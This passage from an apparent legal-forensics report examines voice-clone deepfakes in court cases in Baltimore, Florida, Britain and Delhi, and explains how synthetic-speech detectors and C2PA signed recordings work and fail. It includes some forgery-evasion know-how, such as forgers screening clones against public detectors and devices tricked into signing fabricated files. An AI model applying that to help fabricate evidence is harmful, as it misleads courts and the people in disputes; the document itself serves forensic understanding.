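On January 17, 2024, a fake recording began to spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. One Instagram account that carried it had 261,000 followers (Segelbaum and Griffin, *‘Life will never be the same’*, 2025). On April 25, police arrested the school's former athletic director, Dazhon Darien.

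Police had asked outside specialists to examine the audio. The Associated Press reported from the charging papers that one professor found traces of AI-generated speech that had been edited afterwards, while another concluded that the audio had been spliced together from several recordings. Under either explanation, it was not an unaltered recording of Eiswert. Neither professor could identify who made the fake, because a clone reproduces the target's voice, not the voice of the person who made it.

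The police relied on ordinary records to connect Darien with the recording. Somebody had emailed it to members of staff before it spread, and investigators linked the sending account to him. *Former Pikesville High Employee Arrested for Trying to Frame Principal as Racist* (Lapin, 2024) adds that, according to the authorities, Darien had used the school's network to reach OpenAI's software. This is weak evidence that he made the clone, because OpenAI did not offer the public a tool for copying a particular person's voice in January 2024. The network records suggest an interest in AI, and perhaps help with a script. The email account was better evidence because it connected him with the file itself. The police also alleged a motive, accusing him of theft and of retaliating against the principal.

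In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanor, disrupting school operations, and Judge Jan Alexander sentenced him to four months in jail. According to Newsday, such a plea acknowledges the evidence without directly admitting guilt, and the Baltimore Banner says it concedes that prosecutors had enough evidence for a conviction. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much each kind of evidence proved, and the case sets no precedent on the reliability of the audio analysis.

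If the mother faked the voicemail, she would have needed a voice sample, a cloning tool and a way to get the result onto her phone, and each of those may have left a record. The father's lawyer can ask the court to order her to produce her accounts with cloning services, her payments and her downloads. The police in Baltimore County could use search warrants and had three months to investigate, while a parent in a custody dispute has less power and usually less money. Finding nothing would not clear the mother, because she could have used a computer nobody knows about.

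### An eighteen-minute call in Florida

Unlike the Pikesville clip, which was short and believable, the fake recording that fooled Lauren Peffer was long and unconvincing. Peffer, a lawyer who later became a judge, ran for a seat on the county court in Broward County, Florida, in 2024. Seeking the endorsement of the *South Florida Sun Sentinel*, she wrote that recent revelations from the Ninth Circuit, a court district in another part of the state, had exposed an image crisis among Florida's judges. She was relying on an e-book by a dismissed court employee, which she had not read. When the newspaper questioned her, she sent a link to the recording.

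The Florida Judicial Qualifications Commission's *Notice of Formal Charges* (2025) describes a recording of a supposed eighteen-minute call among the Ninth Circuit's chief judge and two justices of the Florida Supreme Court. The commission found that the voices resembled the real ones, but that the manner of speech, the tone and much of the content were unrealistic. In one passage, the chief judge tells the justices that her predecessor would like to be buried under the Lincoln Memorial in a solid gold coffin. The commission concluded that the recording was probably the product of "computer manipulation or generative-AI". It cited no laboratory test and had little need of one, because the three supposed participants could deny the call and the content was so implausible.

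In *Answer to Formal Charges*, Peffer (2025) admitted that she had heard the passage about the coffin before sending the link, which another lawyer had forwarded to her, and that she had not checked the recording. She denied that there had been clear evidence it was fake, but wrote that when she later listened without distraction, it was immediately apparent that the call was a deepfake. Both statements can be true if she was only half listening the first time. Barrington's listeners had to play every clip to the end and pass attention checks, so distracted people may do worse than the listeners in the experiments did.

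The commission later amended its charges, which LexBlog reproduced, narrowing the case to a single provision of the judicial code, Canon 7A(3)(b). After a hearing, its panel found the judge grossly negligent and held that her lack of intent did not excuse her. Abusive Discretion (2026) reports that on February 27 the panel recommended a 30-day suspension, a public reprimand, a $10,000 fine and payment of costs. The Florida Supreme Court approved the suspension on October 9, according to Law360's *Fla. Judge Suspended For 30 Days Over Bogus Recording*.

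Nobody had offered the call as evidence at a trial, and she was disciplined for failing to check it, not for failing to hear the difference. She could easily have checked by asking any of the three judges, none of whom had reason to lie about a call that never happened. The father's denial is weaker evidence, because he would deny the voicemail whether or not he had left it. His lawyer also cannot count on the script being absurd, because someone faking a forty-second message to harm a specific enemy has every reason to make it dull and plausible.

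### A doctored recording in a British custody case

The earliest reported case is also the most similar to the parents' dispute. Byron James, a family lawyer in Dubai, represented a father living there in a custody dispute before a British court. The mother produced a recording in which the father appeared to make violent threats, and his side's experts showed that it was false. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains family courts to the public, traces the story to a *Daily Telegraph* report of January 2020 and to James's own tweets. *Counsel*'s *Deepfakes in the courts* dates the challenge to 2019 and reports that the mother made the recording with the help of online forums.

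The case may not have involved a deepfake, though lawyers have cited it ever since as the first one used in court. In Ryan's *'Deepfake' audio evidence used in UK court to discredit Dubai dad*, James describes a real recording of his client that somebody had "heavily doctored" to include words the client never used. That is an edit, which tape examiners in 1973 would have understood. Legal Cheek's *Byron James says his client’s voice was manipulated to create fake recording* reports instead that the forger used voice-forging software. A retelling by Western Independent (2023) goes further, with the experts discovering a computer-generated clone of the father's voice.

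Editing is the more likely explanation. The experts obtained the audio files, and *Western Independent* reports that the file's metadata revealed the forgery. Metadata can show that an editing program saved a file after the date of the conversation, but not that a voice is synthetic. The free cloning tools of 2019 also sounded rough, while moving words from one part of a recording to another needed only a free audio editor and an online tutorial. The public accounts come from one side's lawyer, so they don't rule out that the mother synthesized a few words and inserted them.

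The father won because his experts could examine the files themselves. In the parents' case, the mother's lawyer has a copy that was sent through a messaging app, which would probably have stripped out the information that exposed the British recording. The Transparency Project told James's story while discussing another family case, in which somebody had digitally altered a drug-test report before it reached the court. The judge ordered that future reports come directly from the testing agency. A judge with doubts about the voicemail could likewise ask the mother's carrier, with her consent, to send the court any copy it still has.

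## Software and experts that look for synthetic speech

If the father says the voicemail is a clone, somebody has to work out whether a person or a computer produced the sound. Programs called detectors address this question by scoring a recording as genuine or synthetic. Much of the research behind them was first done to protect voice-login systems from impostors.

### What a detector measures

Early detectors relied on measurements that engineers chose by hand. One common set is the linear frequency cepstral coefficients. For each short slice of a recording, software measures the energy in K frequency bands of equal width and takes the logarithm of each energy. It then condenses those K values into a few coefficients:

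cₙ = Σₖ log(Eₖ) · cos(πn(k − ½) / K)

Here Eₖ is the energy in band k, counting from the lowest, and each value of n gives one coefficient. The first, c₁, is larger when more of the energy is at low frequencies. With four bands whose log energies are 6, 5, 3 and 2, c₁ is 4.5. If a poor vocoder raised the last value to 4 by putting too much energy into the top band, c₁ would fall to 2.6.

Voice-comparison software usually divides sound into frequency bands that get wider as the frequency rises, roughly as human hearing does. Designers of synthetic-speech detectors preferred bands of equal width because many synthetic voices had errors at high frequencies, where listeners notice little. Telephone recordings, however, lose most of those frequencies.

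A classifier then checks how well the coefficients fit two statistical models, one built from genuine speech and the other from synthetic speech:

score = log p(c | genuine) − log p(c | synthetic)

The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and a positive score favors genuine speech. Voice examiners report the same quantity, but for a different pair of hypotheses.

The next detectors were neural networks that take in the sound wave itself and learn which patterns to use. RawNet2 and AASIST, which researchers still use as reference points, process four seconds of audio (64,000 samples) at a time. Such a network learns any difference between the genuine and fake files in its training data, including accidental ones. In some older collections, the fakes had less silence at the beginning and end, and detectors learned to use that.

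The best recent detectors start from a large self-supervised speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, which learns from a huge quantity of ordinary, unlabeled speech by predicting hidden stretches of sound. The detector's designer adds a small classifier and trains the combination on labeled examples of genuine and synthetic speech. Because the speech model has already processed recordings of many voices, microphones and rooms, the classifier should be less likely to mistake an unusual genuine recording for a fake.

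### The equal error rate

A detector gives each recording a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off below which a recording counts as fake. Suppose a higher score means the recording is more likely to be genuine. Five genuine recordings score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.3, and five clones score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags one genuine recording in five (a false alarm) and passes one clone in five (a miss). Both error rates are 20%, so that is the detector's equal error rate. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 removes the false alarm but lets two clones through. Raising it to 0.65 catches every clone but flags two genuine recordings.

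Many papers in this field reverse the usual meanings of "miss" and "false alarm", so that a miss is a genuine recording the detector rejected and a false alarm is a synthetic one it accepted. A lawyer who quotes their figures has to check which error each one describes.

### The ASVspoof challenges

To compare detectors fairly, researchers have run a series of public contests called ASVspoof, short for automatic speaker verification spoofing. Teams train their detectors on labeled recordings, then score a large unlabeled set, and the organizers count the errors. The fakes in the unlabeled set come from different tools than those in the training set. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes how collections of recordings became harder for detectors as voice-faking technology changed.

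| Edition | What it tested |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Text-to-speech and voice conversion |
| 2017 | Genuine recordings replayed through a loudspeaker |
| 2019 | Fakes made with neural networks such as WaveNet, and replays |
| 2021 | The effects of telephone lines and file compression |
| ASVspoof 5, run in 2024 | Speech from almost 2,000 people using their own equipment, and fakes tuned to fool detectors |

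ASVspoof 5 was still the latest edition in June 2026, according to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026). Earlier editions used studio recordings of about a hundred speakers. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in *ASVspoof 5* that the organizers of the new edition gave audiobook readings by volunteers to specialists in speech synthesis. Much as a careful forger would, the specialists cloned the voices, tested the clones against stand-in detectors, and adjusted their tools until the clones evaded detection better.

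The organizers' baselines, RawNet2 and AASIST, had done well on earlier editions of the challenge but had equal error rates of 36% and 29% on this one. The best team limited to the challenge's own training data reached 8.61%, and the best team that could also use large pretrained speech models reached 2.59%. For the teams without pretrained models, the hardest fakes to detect came from MaryTTS, an older program that joins fragments of recorded speech.

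The organizers no longer rank teams by equal error rate, because finding the cut-off that equalizes the errors requires knowing which recordings are fake. They use a cost instead:

cost = β × (share of genuine recordings rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The weight β reflects how common fakes are and how serious each mistake is. The organizers assumed that one recording in twenty is fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording, so β = (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. These assumptions concern voice-login systems and social media, and a court might not share them. If a judge thought the two mistakes equally serious, β would be 19 with the same share of fakes, and the detector would need a setting that almost never rejects a genuine recording.

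The winning detector did badly on a second measure of error, which fixed the cut-off in advance. Its result was 1.0, the same as accepting every recording. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in a second paper, *ASVspoof 5*, traced this to a mismatch of scales. The team's scores ran from 0 to 1, but the cut-off was −log(1.9), or −0.64, so every fake scored above it and was accepted. Converting each score y to log(y / (1 − y)) removed most of the problem. For example, a suspicious score of 0.3 becomes −0.85, which is below the cut-off. Another team, which had calibrated its scores from the start, got 0.14 at the same cut-off. A product that separates fakes from genuine speech well can therefore still give useless verdicts if its maker chose a cut-off that doesn't suit its scores.

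### Recordings from outside the laboratory

Detectors lose much of their accuracy on material unlike their training data. Wang and colleagues asked the leading teams to run their detectors on other collections, and four agreed. Their equal error rates were 3.3 to 4.3% on ASVspoof 5 but 6.9 to 14.7% on In-the-Wild, a set of genuine and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians from social media and video sites. The rates were 10.4 to 26.6% on earlier ASVspoof editions, whose fakes came from older tools, so the detectors struggled more because the material was unfamiliar than because the forgeries were better.

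The organizers also trained their own detector on ASVspoof 5 alone. It had an equal error rate of 2.5% on In-the-Wild, better than any of the four leading teams, although it did worse than they did on ASVspoof 5 itself. Its rate was 21.7% on Codecfake, a collection of fakes made with neural codecs, and 24.1% on one set from a Chinese challenge, so a good result on one collection does not reliably predict a good result on another.

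For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that social media users, journalists and others had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit checking service. They ran three free audio detectors as their developers had released them, then retrained each on 60% of the collection and tested it on the rest.

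| Detector | Equal error rate as released | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 55.2% | 17.0% |
| RawNet2 | 48.2% | 20.9% |
| P3, built on a self-supervised model | 43.0% | 15.4% |

All three detectors had been nearly perfect on ASVspoof 2019, but as released they did about as well as chance on recordings from 2024. Retraining recovered much of the accuracy, which suggests that current training data matters more than the design of the network. Even after retraining, accuracy was about 7% lower on languages other than English, about 8% lower with background noise and about 18% lower with music behind the voice.

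The best commercial product identified 89% of the recordings correctly. Based on the other figures that Chandra and colleagues give, it missed about 16% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 7% of the genuine recordings. These figures probably overstate the products' accuracy, because the labels depended partly on commercial detectors. When the researchers could not trace a recording to its source, they labeled it fake only if it had a suspicious feature and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

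Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would be at least 90% accurate. They base this on how often two members of their team chose the same label, but both could be wrong. Their analysts could also look for the original video or a fact-checker's report, and a voicemail between two parents is unlikely to have been fact-checked.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that audits of commercial tools on political deepfakes and blind tests of public checking sites have found a similar loss of accuracy, although the paper is mostly about pictures and video.

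### What a "fake" verdict is worth

Even a detector with low error rates can be wrong most of the times it flags a recording if few of the recordings it tests are clones. Suppose a detector misses 10% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If 100 of 10,000 recordings are clones, it flags 90 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 genuine recordings, so only about 15% of the flagged recordings are clones. If half of the 10,000 are clones, it flags 4,500 clones and 250 genuine recordings, so about 95% of the flagged recordings are clones.

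| Share of recordings that are clones | "Fake" verdicts that are right | "Genuine" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 90% |

The detector's "fake" verdict has the same likelihood ratio in every row, 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so the chance that a recording flagged as fake is a clone depends on how likely a clone was before anyone ran the software. Nobody knows what share of disputed voicemails are clones, so the judge has to estimate that starting probability from the other evidence. If the carriers' records show that the father's own phone called the mother at that minute, the judge might put the chance of a clone near 1 in 100, and the voicemail would probably be genuine even after a "fake" verdict. If the records show no such call, she might start near 1 in 2, and the same verdict would be close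 to decisive.

Commercial tools often report a percentage instead of a verdict. In *86% fake* (2026), Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, a forensic analyst and two lawyers, complain that these percentages come without context or alternative explanations. An expert also can't interpret the percentage without knowing what share of the tool's training recordings were fake. If half were fake and the score is otherwise accurate, 86% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.86 / 0.14, or about 6. In the ASVspoof 5 training data, however, almost 90% of the recordings are fake. For a tool that started from that proportion, a score of 86% would be slight evidence that the recording was genuine.

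Running more detectors helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes on the same recording. Wang and colleagues found that the leading systems have become alike in design, and they often learn from the same data. If three independent detectors each flagged the voicemail with a ratio of 18, the combined ratio would be 18³, or 5,832. With three similar detectors, it could be little more than 18.

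### What an examiner can add

A human examiner can check things that a detector ignores, such as the echo of the room. Speech indoors reflects off the walls and dies away at a rate that depends on the size of the room and what is in it. If that rate changes halfway through a message, or one sentence has no echo while its neighbors do, somebody may have inserted part of the recording. A sudden change in background noise or a jump in the phase of mains hum can also indicate an edit.

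The examiner can also analyze the file's structure. An audio file consists of blocks of data in a particular order, some holding sound and others holding labels such as the name of the encoding program. Phones, apps and cloning services each arrange these blocks in their own way. An examiner can compare the file's raw bytes with those of test recordings made on the same model of phone, with the same software version, and exported by the same steps. If the mother's file is supposed to be a direct export from her phone but its blocks match the downloads of a cloning service, she would need to explain the mismatch. Zotovic and colleagues consider this analysis easier to reproduce and defend than a detector's score, because file formats stay stable and another expert can check every byte.

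Examiners disagree about how well they can identify synthetic speech from the voice itself. An article in *Forensic Magazine* suggested that a trained analyst could recognize it from odd timing, overly smooth changes in the spectrum or missing natural variation. ronin4n6labs' *When Claims Outpace Science*, an examiner's blog post from January 2026, replies that these signs, like missing breaths and missing room sound, are useful leads, but that nobody has measured how often they occur in genuine recordings. The post recommends that experts testify, "We cannot directly detect AI-generated audio." They could still report features that do not fit a live person speaking into a real device.

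That wording is too pessimistic about software, since the best detectors clearly separate real and synthetic speech in some conditions, but it is sensible advice for an expert working by ear. The cues it covers also become less reliable as cloning tools get better at copying a sample's background noise, and a clone played aloud picks up real echo from the room.

### The voicemail after compression

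All of these methods would work poorly on the file that the mother's lawyer holds. The messaging app probably rebuilt it, so its blocks and labels would be the app's whether the mother had forwarded a genuine message or a clone. To learn anything from the structure, an examiner needs the message still on the handset or the export that the mother made from it.

If somebody played a cloned voice over a phone call, even the handset's recording file would look normal, so an examiner could detect the clone only from the sound. But telephone and messaging codecs leave distortions that a detector could mistake for signs of synthesis.

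ASVspoof 5 tested detectors on recordings passed through several codecs, including the mobile codec described earlier, at 4.75 to 12.2 kilobits a second, and Opus, which many internet calling apps use, at as little as 4 kilobits a second. Neural codecs caused the most errors, followed by codecs that work at the telephone rate of 8,000 samples a second. The better detectors with pretrained models still performed reasonably well on telephone codecs.

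The voicemail could be harder to assess than the recordings in those tests for two reasons. It has been compressed several times, and the only double compression in the challenge combined MP3 with a neural codec. The challenge also fed its telephone fakes straight into the line, whereas somebody faking the voicemail might play the fake through a loudspeaker held to a phone, which adds the effects of the loudspeaker, the room and the phone's microphone. Earlier editions of ASVspoof had a task for sound replayed in a room, but the latest one dropped it.

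Wang and colleagues also warn that genuine speech sent through a neural codec can pick up the same traces as a clone. VALL-E and similar systems generate speech with the decoder of such a codec, so if telephone or messaging companies widely adopted neural codecs, a detector that relied on those traces would flag ordinary calls.

For a defensible result, an expert would therefore have to test the detector on recordings that had been transmitted and processed the same way. She could have several men leave angry messages on the mother's voicemail service, play clones of their voices over the same phone line, and export and forward everything as the mother did. If the detector flagged none of 60 genuine messages, the expert could say with about 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate on such messages was below 5%, since a detector with a 5% rate would produce no false alarms in 60 messages only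 about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 messages, which few parents in a custody dispute could pay for.

### Detection under *Daubert*

Suppose the father's expert runs a commercial detector on the voicemail and it returns "86% fake". Under Rule 702 the father must persuade the judge that the method is more likely than not reliable, and the *Daubert* factors that ended the use of voiceprints now apply to the detector. (A federal draft, Rule 707, would apply the same requirements to some machine output that a party offers without an expert, but it has not taken effect.)

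Developers regularly test detectors, and much of this work has passed peer review. Wang and colleagues published their evaluation of ASVspoof 5 in an engineering journal in April 2026. But those tests covered research systems, and lawyers usually use commercial products. Chandra and colleagues tested products from companies including Pindrop, Reality Defender and Hive, but their contracts required them to leave the names out of the results, so a lawyer cannot tell from the paper whether the tool in the case is the one that reached 89%. Vendors also update their products, so an opposing expert who runs the same file six months later may get a different score.

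The error rate is the weakest point. Wang and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues report equal error rates from 1.1% to 55%, depending on the detector and the recordings, and none of those rates is for forwarded voicemails. A judge who followed *Angleton* could call the error rate unknown, as Judge Rosenthal did with voiceprints. According to the ronin4n6labs post, no published validation study meets forensic requirements, and as of January 2026 SWGDE had no document on synthetic audio. An expert therefore has no professional standard to follow when choosing a tool, setting the cut-off or wording a conclusion.

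Scientists accept detectors as research tools, but that doesn't mean they accept one person's verdict on one recording. Judges may also object that nobody can explain a detector's score. Zotovic and colleagues argue that if an expert can't explain in plain language how a tool reached its conclusion, the tool probably does not belong in court. Some researchers are trying to explain verdicts by linking them to particular speech sounds. However, Rule 702 requires reliability, and thorough testing on similar material can show that an opaque method is reliable. Examiners already use neural networks for voice comparison on that basis.

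The best argument for admitting the testimony is that the alternative, a judge listening to the voicemail and forming an impression, is worse. In Barrington's experiment, a listener's judgment that a recording was fake had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, compared with about 12 for the best commercial product in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. The two tests used different recordings, but the gap is large. Under *Daubert*, cross-examination and contrary evidence are the traditional ways to attack shaky testimony that meets the threshold. Custody cases also usually have no jury that might give a percentage too much weight.

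The main argument against detectors is that forgers can use them too. If each version of a clone had an independent 10% chance of passing a detector, a forger who made fifty would have a 99.5% chance that at least one passed. The real figure would be lower because versions from the same tool resemble one another, but anyone can keep testing new versions on a public detector.

This screening weakens a "genuine" verdict more than a "fake" one. If half of all forgers screened their clones in this way and always succeeded, the detector from the base-rate example would flag 45% of clones instead of 90%. Its "fake" verdict would still have a likelihood ratio of 0.45 / 0.05 = 9, because forgers can't change how often it flags genuine recordings. Its "genuine" verdict would fall from 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 to 0.95 / 0.55 = 1.7. So a flag could help the father considerably, provided his expert had measured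 false alarms on telephone audio, but the mother would gain little from an expert who found no sign of synthesis.

### An alleged extortion call in Delhi

In September 2026 a judge of the Delhi High Court in India sent a disputed recording to a laboratory before deciding anything about it, as Thapliyal (2026) reported on September 29 in *AI-Generated Voice Claim*. BPTP Limited, a real estate company, had accused the defendants in its lawsuit of deliberately disobeying an earlier order of the court. According to Webindia123's *Delhi HC orders CBIs CFSL to examine disputed audio in BPTP case* (2026), the company's lawyer asked the court to hear a recording of about twelve minutes in which one defendant, Nitin Naresh, appeared to demand money from a BPTP representative, Jai Shankar. Naresh, who was representing himself, denied that the conversation had taken place, suggested that the recording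 was a modified clone of his voice, and asked for a forensic examination.

Justice Tushar Rao Gedela said the allegations could have serious repercussions and the court should establish whether the recording was true before reaching any conclusion. The judge ordered the court's registrar to seal a copy of the recording and send it to the Central Forensic Science Laboratory in New Delhi, which is attached to the Central Bureau of Investigation. The laboratory was also to receive the original recording and the device that allegedly made it, and to determine the recording's hash.

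Having the phone allows a better examination than is possible with the forwarded copy of the voicemail. The laboratory can check whether the court's copy matches the file on the phone, look for traces of other software, and make test recordings for comparison. Those steps might reveal whether someone on BPTP's side had generated the whole conversation on a computer and copied it onto the phone. They would not expose an impostor who called Shankar and spoke through voice-conversion software, because the phone would have recorded a real call. Call records and Shankar's own account of the conversation would be more useful for detecting that.

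The judge gave the laboratory four weeks to report and listed the case for November 2. No result appears to have become public by early December. The laboratory was to submit its report to the court in a sealed cover. Until the judge shows it to the parties, neither can ask which tests the laboratory ran or how often those tests are wrong.

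## Recorders that sign what they capture

The Delhi laboratory must work out afterward whether a phone made the recording stored on it. A recorder could settle much of that question in advance by digitally signing each file as it saves it. This is device attestation, cryptographic evidence that a particular device captured a file and that nobody has changed it since. A signing recorder starts the chain of custody moments after the sound reaches the microphone, while an examiner's hash protects a file only from the day she collects it.

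### From microphone to signature

A signature depends on two matching numbers, called keys. The private key stays inside a protected chip in the recorder, which will use the key but not reveal it. Anyone may have the public key. Signing and checking a recording takes six steps:

1. The recorder finishes the recording and computes a hash of the file.
2. The protected chip combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.
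3. The recorder attaches a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that the public key belongs to a certain manufacturer or model. The authority signs the certificate with its own key, for which a higher authority may have issued another certificate. Together they form a certificate chain.
4. If the recorder is online, it sends the signature to a time-stamping authority, which signs and returns a statement of the current date and time.
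5. Anyone who later receives the file computes the hash again and uses the public key to check it against the signature.
6. The checker follows the chain to an authority on a list of trusted ones, and makes sure that no certificate had expired and that no authority had revoked one (withdrawn it early).

RSA, a common signature method, shows why nobody can sign without the private key. The public key is two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third, d:

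signature = hᵈ mod n

h = signatureᵉ mod n

Here h is the hash, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. If n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a chip signing a hash of 4 computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The checker computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, matching the hash. If someone edited the recording and its hash became 5, the check would fail. To work out d, a forger needs the two prime numbers that multiply to make n. These are easy to find for 33, which is 3 × 11, but real keys use an n of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor it.

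The timestamp shows only the latest time the file could have been created. If the authority stamped a file at 8:31 p.m. on March 3, the file existed by then but could be older.

### How C2PA packages the signature

The main open standard for signed media is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, where "provenance" means a file's history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the coalition to two earlier projects, one led by Adobe and one by the BBC and Microsoft. The coalition's technical specification, C2PA (2026), describes a signed record called a manifest, known to the public as a Content Credential. A manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which device made it; a claim, which lists the assertions; and a claim signature, which protects the claim.

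The manifest must contain two assertions. One lists what the signer says happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, holds a hash of the file. A hash can't cover the manifest that contains it, so the device records which bytes to leave out, and the checker leaves out the same ones. In one of the specification's examples, the device skips 4,213 bytes starting at byte 9,960.

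C2PA works with most common audio formats, including MP3, WAV, Ogg and the MP4 family that phones often use for voice memos. In an MP3 file, the coalition's software stores the manifest in the same block of labels as a song's title and artist, according to the code in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.84.0*. For MP4 files, the device can hash the audio in blocks, so a program can check a long recording piece by piece.

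Editing software that supports C2PA adds a new manifest and keeps a record of the earlier file, called the parent. A lawyer who trims an hour of sound to forty seconds with such software gets an excerpt with a signed link to the original. The other side still needs the original to hear what the lawyer cut.

### Which devices sign sound

Most signing products were built for photographs. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), lists Google's Pixel 10 phones and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon among the products that use C2PA. As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still images but not video. Apple announced a system called Reference Image with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), the phone signs the picture data at the sensor,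 and Apple's cloud service then develops the picture and signs the result. Reference Image is also for photographs and does not use C2PA.

Most signed audio is therefore the soundtrack of a video. A device that signs an MP4 video hashes the soundtrack along with the picture, because both are in the same file. Police body-worn cameras record sound too, but departments generally protect the footage after upload, with hashes and access logs in an evidence-management system. Whether the camera itself signs each file depends on the model, so a lawyer has to ask the manufacturer.

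Human rights groups built signing tools years before phone makers did. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that WITNESS, a group that helps people film abuses, began building one with the Guardian Project's developers about fifteen years ago. The tool is now called ProofMode. At the time, people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake, so the liar's dividend was a problem well before voice cloning was cheap.

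### The eyeWitness app in court

The International Bar Association (IBA) launched another such tool, the eyeWitness to Atrocities app, in 2015. Debevoise's *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018) explains that the app stores footage with data about where and when the user took it, and keeps both inside the app until the user sends them to a secure server. Volunteer lawyers then review the material. A court that accepts such footage relies largely on the organization that runs the server, much as it would rely on a police evidence room.

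In 2018 a mobile military court in Kalehe, in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, tried two members of a Rwandan rebel group for war crimes and crimes against humanity and convicted both. It was the first court anywhere to admit photographs from the app, according to Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes*. The footage showed lawyers visiting a mass grave, and *Mass atrocities?* pointed out that without the full written judgment nobody could say how much it had contributed to the verdict.

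Courts in Ukraine have since relied on the app too. IBA's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage* describes cases about damage to buildings in Kharkiv and one about a business that filed its taxes late after bombs destroyed its records. Users in Ukraine have sent in more than 55,000 photos, videos and audio recordings. But the Congolese and Ukrainian cases concerned graves and damaged buildings, which other people could visit, not a disputed voice.

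### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the father had come to the mother's door and she had recorded the argument on a signing recorder. The checking software reports a valid signature, a trusted certificate and a timestamp of 8:31 p.m. on March 3. The valid signature means that the parts of the file covered by the hash have not changed since the recorder signed them. The trusted certificate means that the signature came from a key that a certificate authority had linked to that model of recorder. The timestamp means that the file existed by 8:31 p.m.

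Everything else about the recording must be proved with other evidence. C2PA's own guide (2025) says that Content Credentials do not indicate whether the information in them is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature ties statements to a key and shows that nobody has changed them, but the person with the key may have signed something false. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, such as whatever the mother said before she pressed the button.

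| If the father says that... | A valid signature is... |
|---|---|
| somebody edited the file afterwards | strong evidence against him, for the parts that the hash covers |
| the mother generated the file on a laptop | evidence against him, if the recorder's protection works |
| she made the recording in April | evidence against him, if the timestamp is reliable |
| she made it a year earlier | little help, because the timestamp sets only a latest date |
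| his cousin was speaking | no help |
| she played a clone into the recorder | no help |
| she left out the first half of the argument | no help |

How strongly a signature counts against the laptop theory depends on how many forgers can obtain one. Suppose the recorder signs 99% of genuine recordings, and one forger in a thousand can get its signature onto a file the recorder never made. A valid signature is then 0.99 / 0.001 = 990 times as likely if the recording is genuine as if the laptop theory is true. If the protection fails and half of forgers can do this, the ratio falls to about 2. Against the theory that the mother played a clone into the recorder, the ratio is 1 however good the protection is, because the recorder signs whatever its microphone picks up.

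Camera makers face the same problem when someone photographs a screen, and InfoQ reports that software developers raised it within days of Apple's announcement. Sony's cameras can check whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image. A similar check for sound would have to tell a live voice from a loudspeaker. Researchers have tested software for this, including in the 2017 ASVspoof challenge, but no signing recorder appears to include it. A signed video of the father shouting at the door would be much stronger evidence than signed sound, since a forger would have to fake his face and movements as well as his voice, and then get the camera to sign the result.

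### When the protection fails

Most security systems protect a device's owner from outsiders, but a signing recorder has to protect the recording from the owner, who in court is often the party offering it as evidence. Young and colleagues consider this very difficult, and they conclude that a conventional offline camera or recorder can't give high-confidence results because its owner usually controls everything that runs on it. A cloud service is safer, since its administrators have good reason to keep it trustworthy. They are more hopeful about phones, which can detect some kinds of tampering by their owners.

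The protection can fail quickly, as it did for Nikon. Nikon (2025) announced a signing service for its Z6 III camera on August 27, 2025. Within weeks a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken, including an AI-generated one of a pug flying an airplane. Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) pointed out that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* then reported that the company would revoke every certificate it had issued.

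Revocation also hurt honest photographers. The flaw had been there since the service began, so no date separates reliable signatures from doubtful ones, and a genuine news photograph from that September now depends on the same kind of revoked certificate as the pug image. Revocation did not reliably stop the fakes either, because other checking sites went on accepting them, according to Heise's *Photo news*.

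Phones have proved less secure than Young and colleagues hoped. In August 2026, Buchanan (2026) reported in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that Android phones could be made to sign files they had never captured, even though their camera app had the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines. As proof, Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that a C2PA checking site accepted as an unedited photograph, and a YouTube video labeled "captured with a camera" that no camera had captured. Software updates can't fully fix the weakness, because part of it is in the hardware of phones people already own. In terms of the earlier calculation, a court can no longer assume that only one forger in a thousand could obtain a signature from such a phone.

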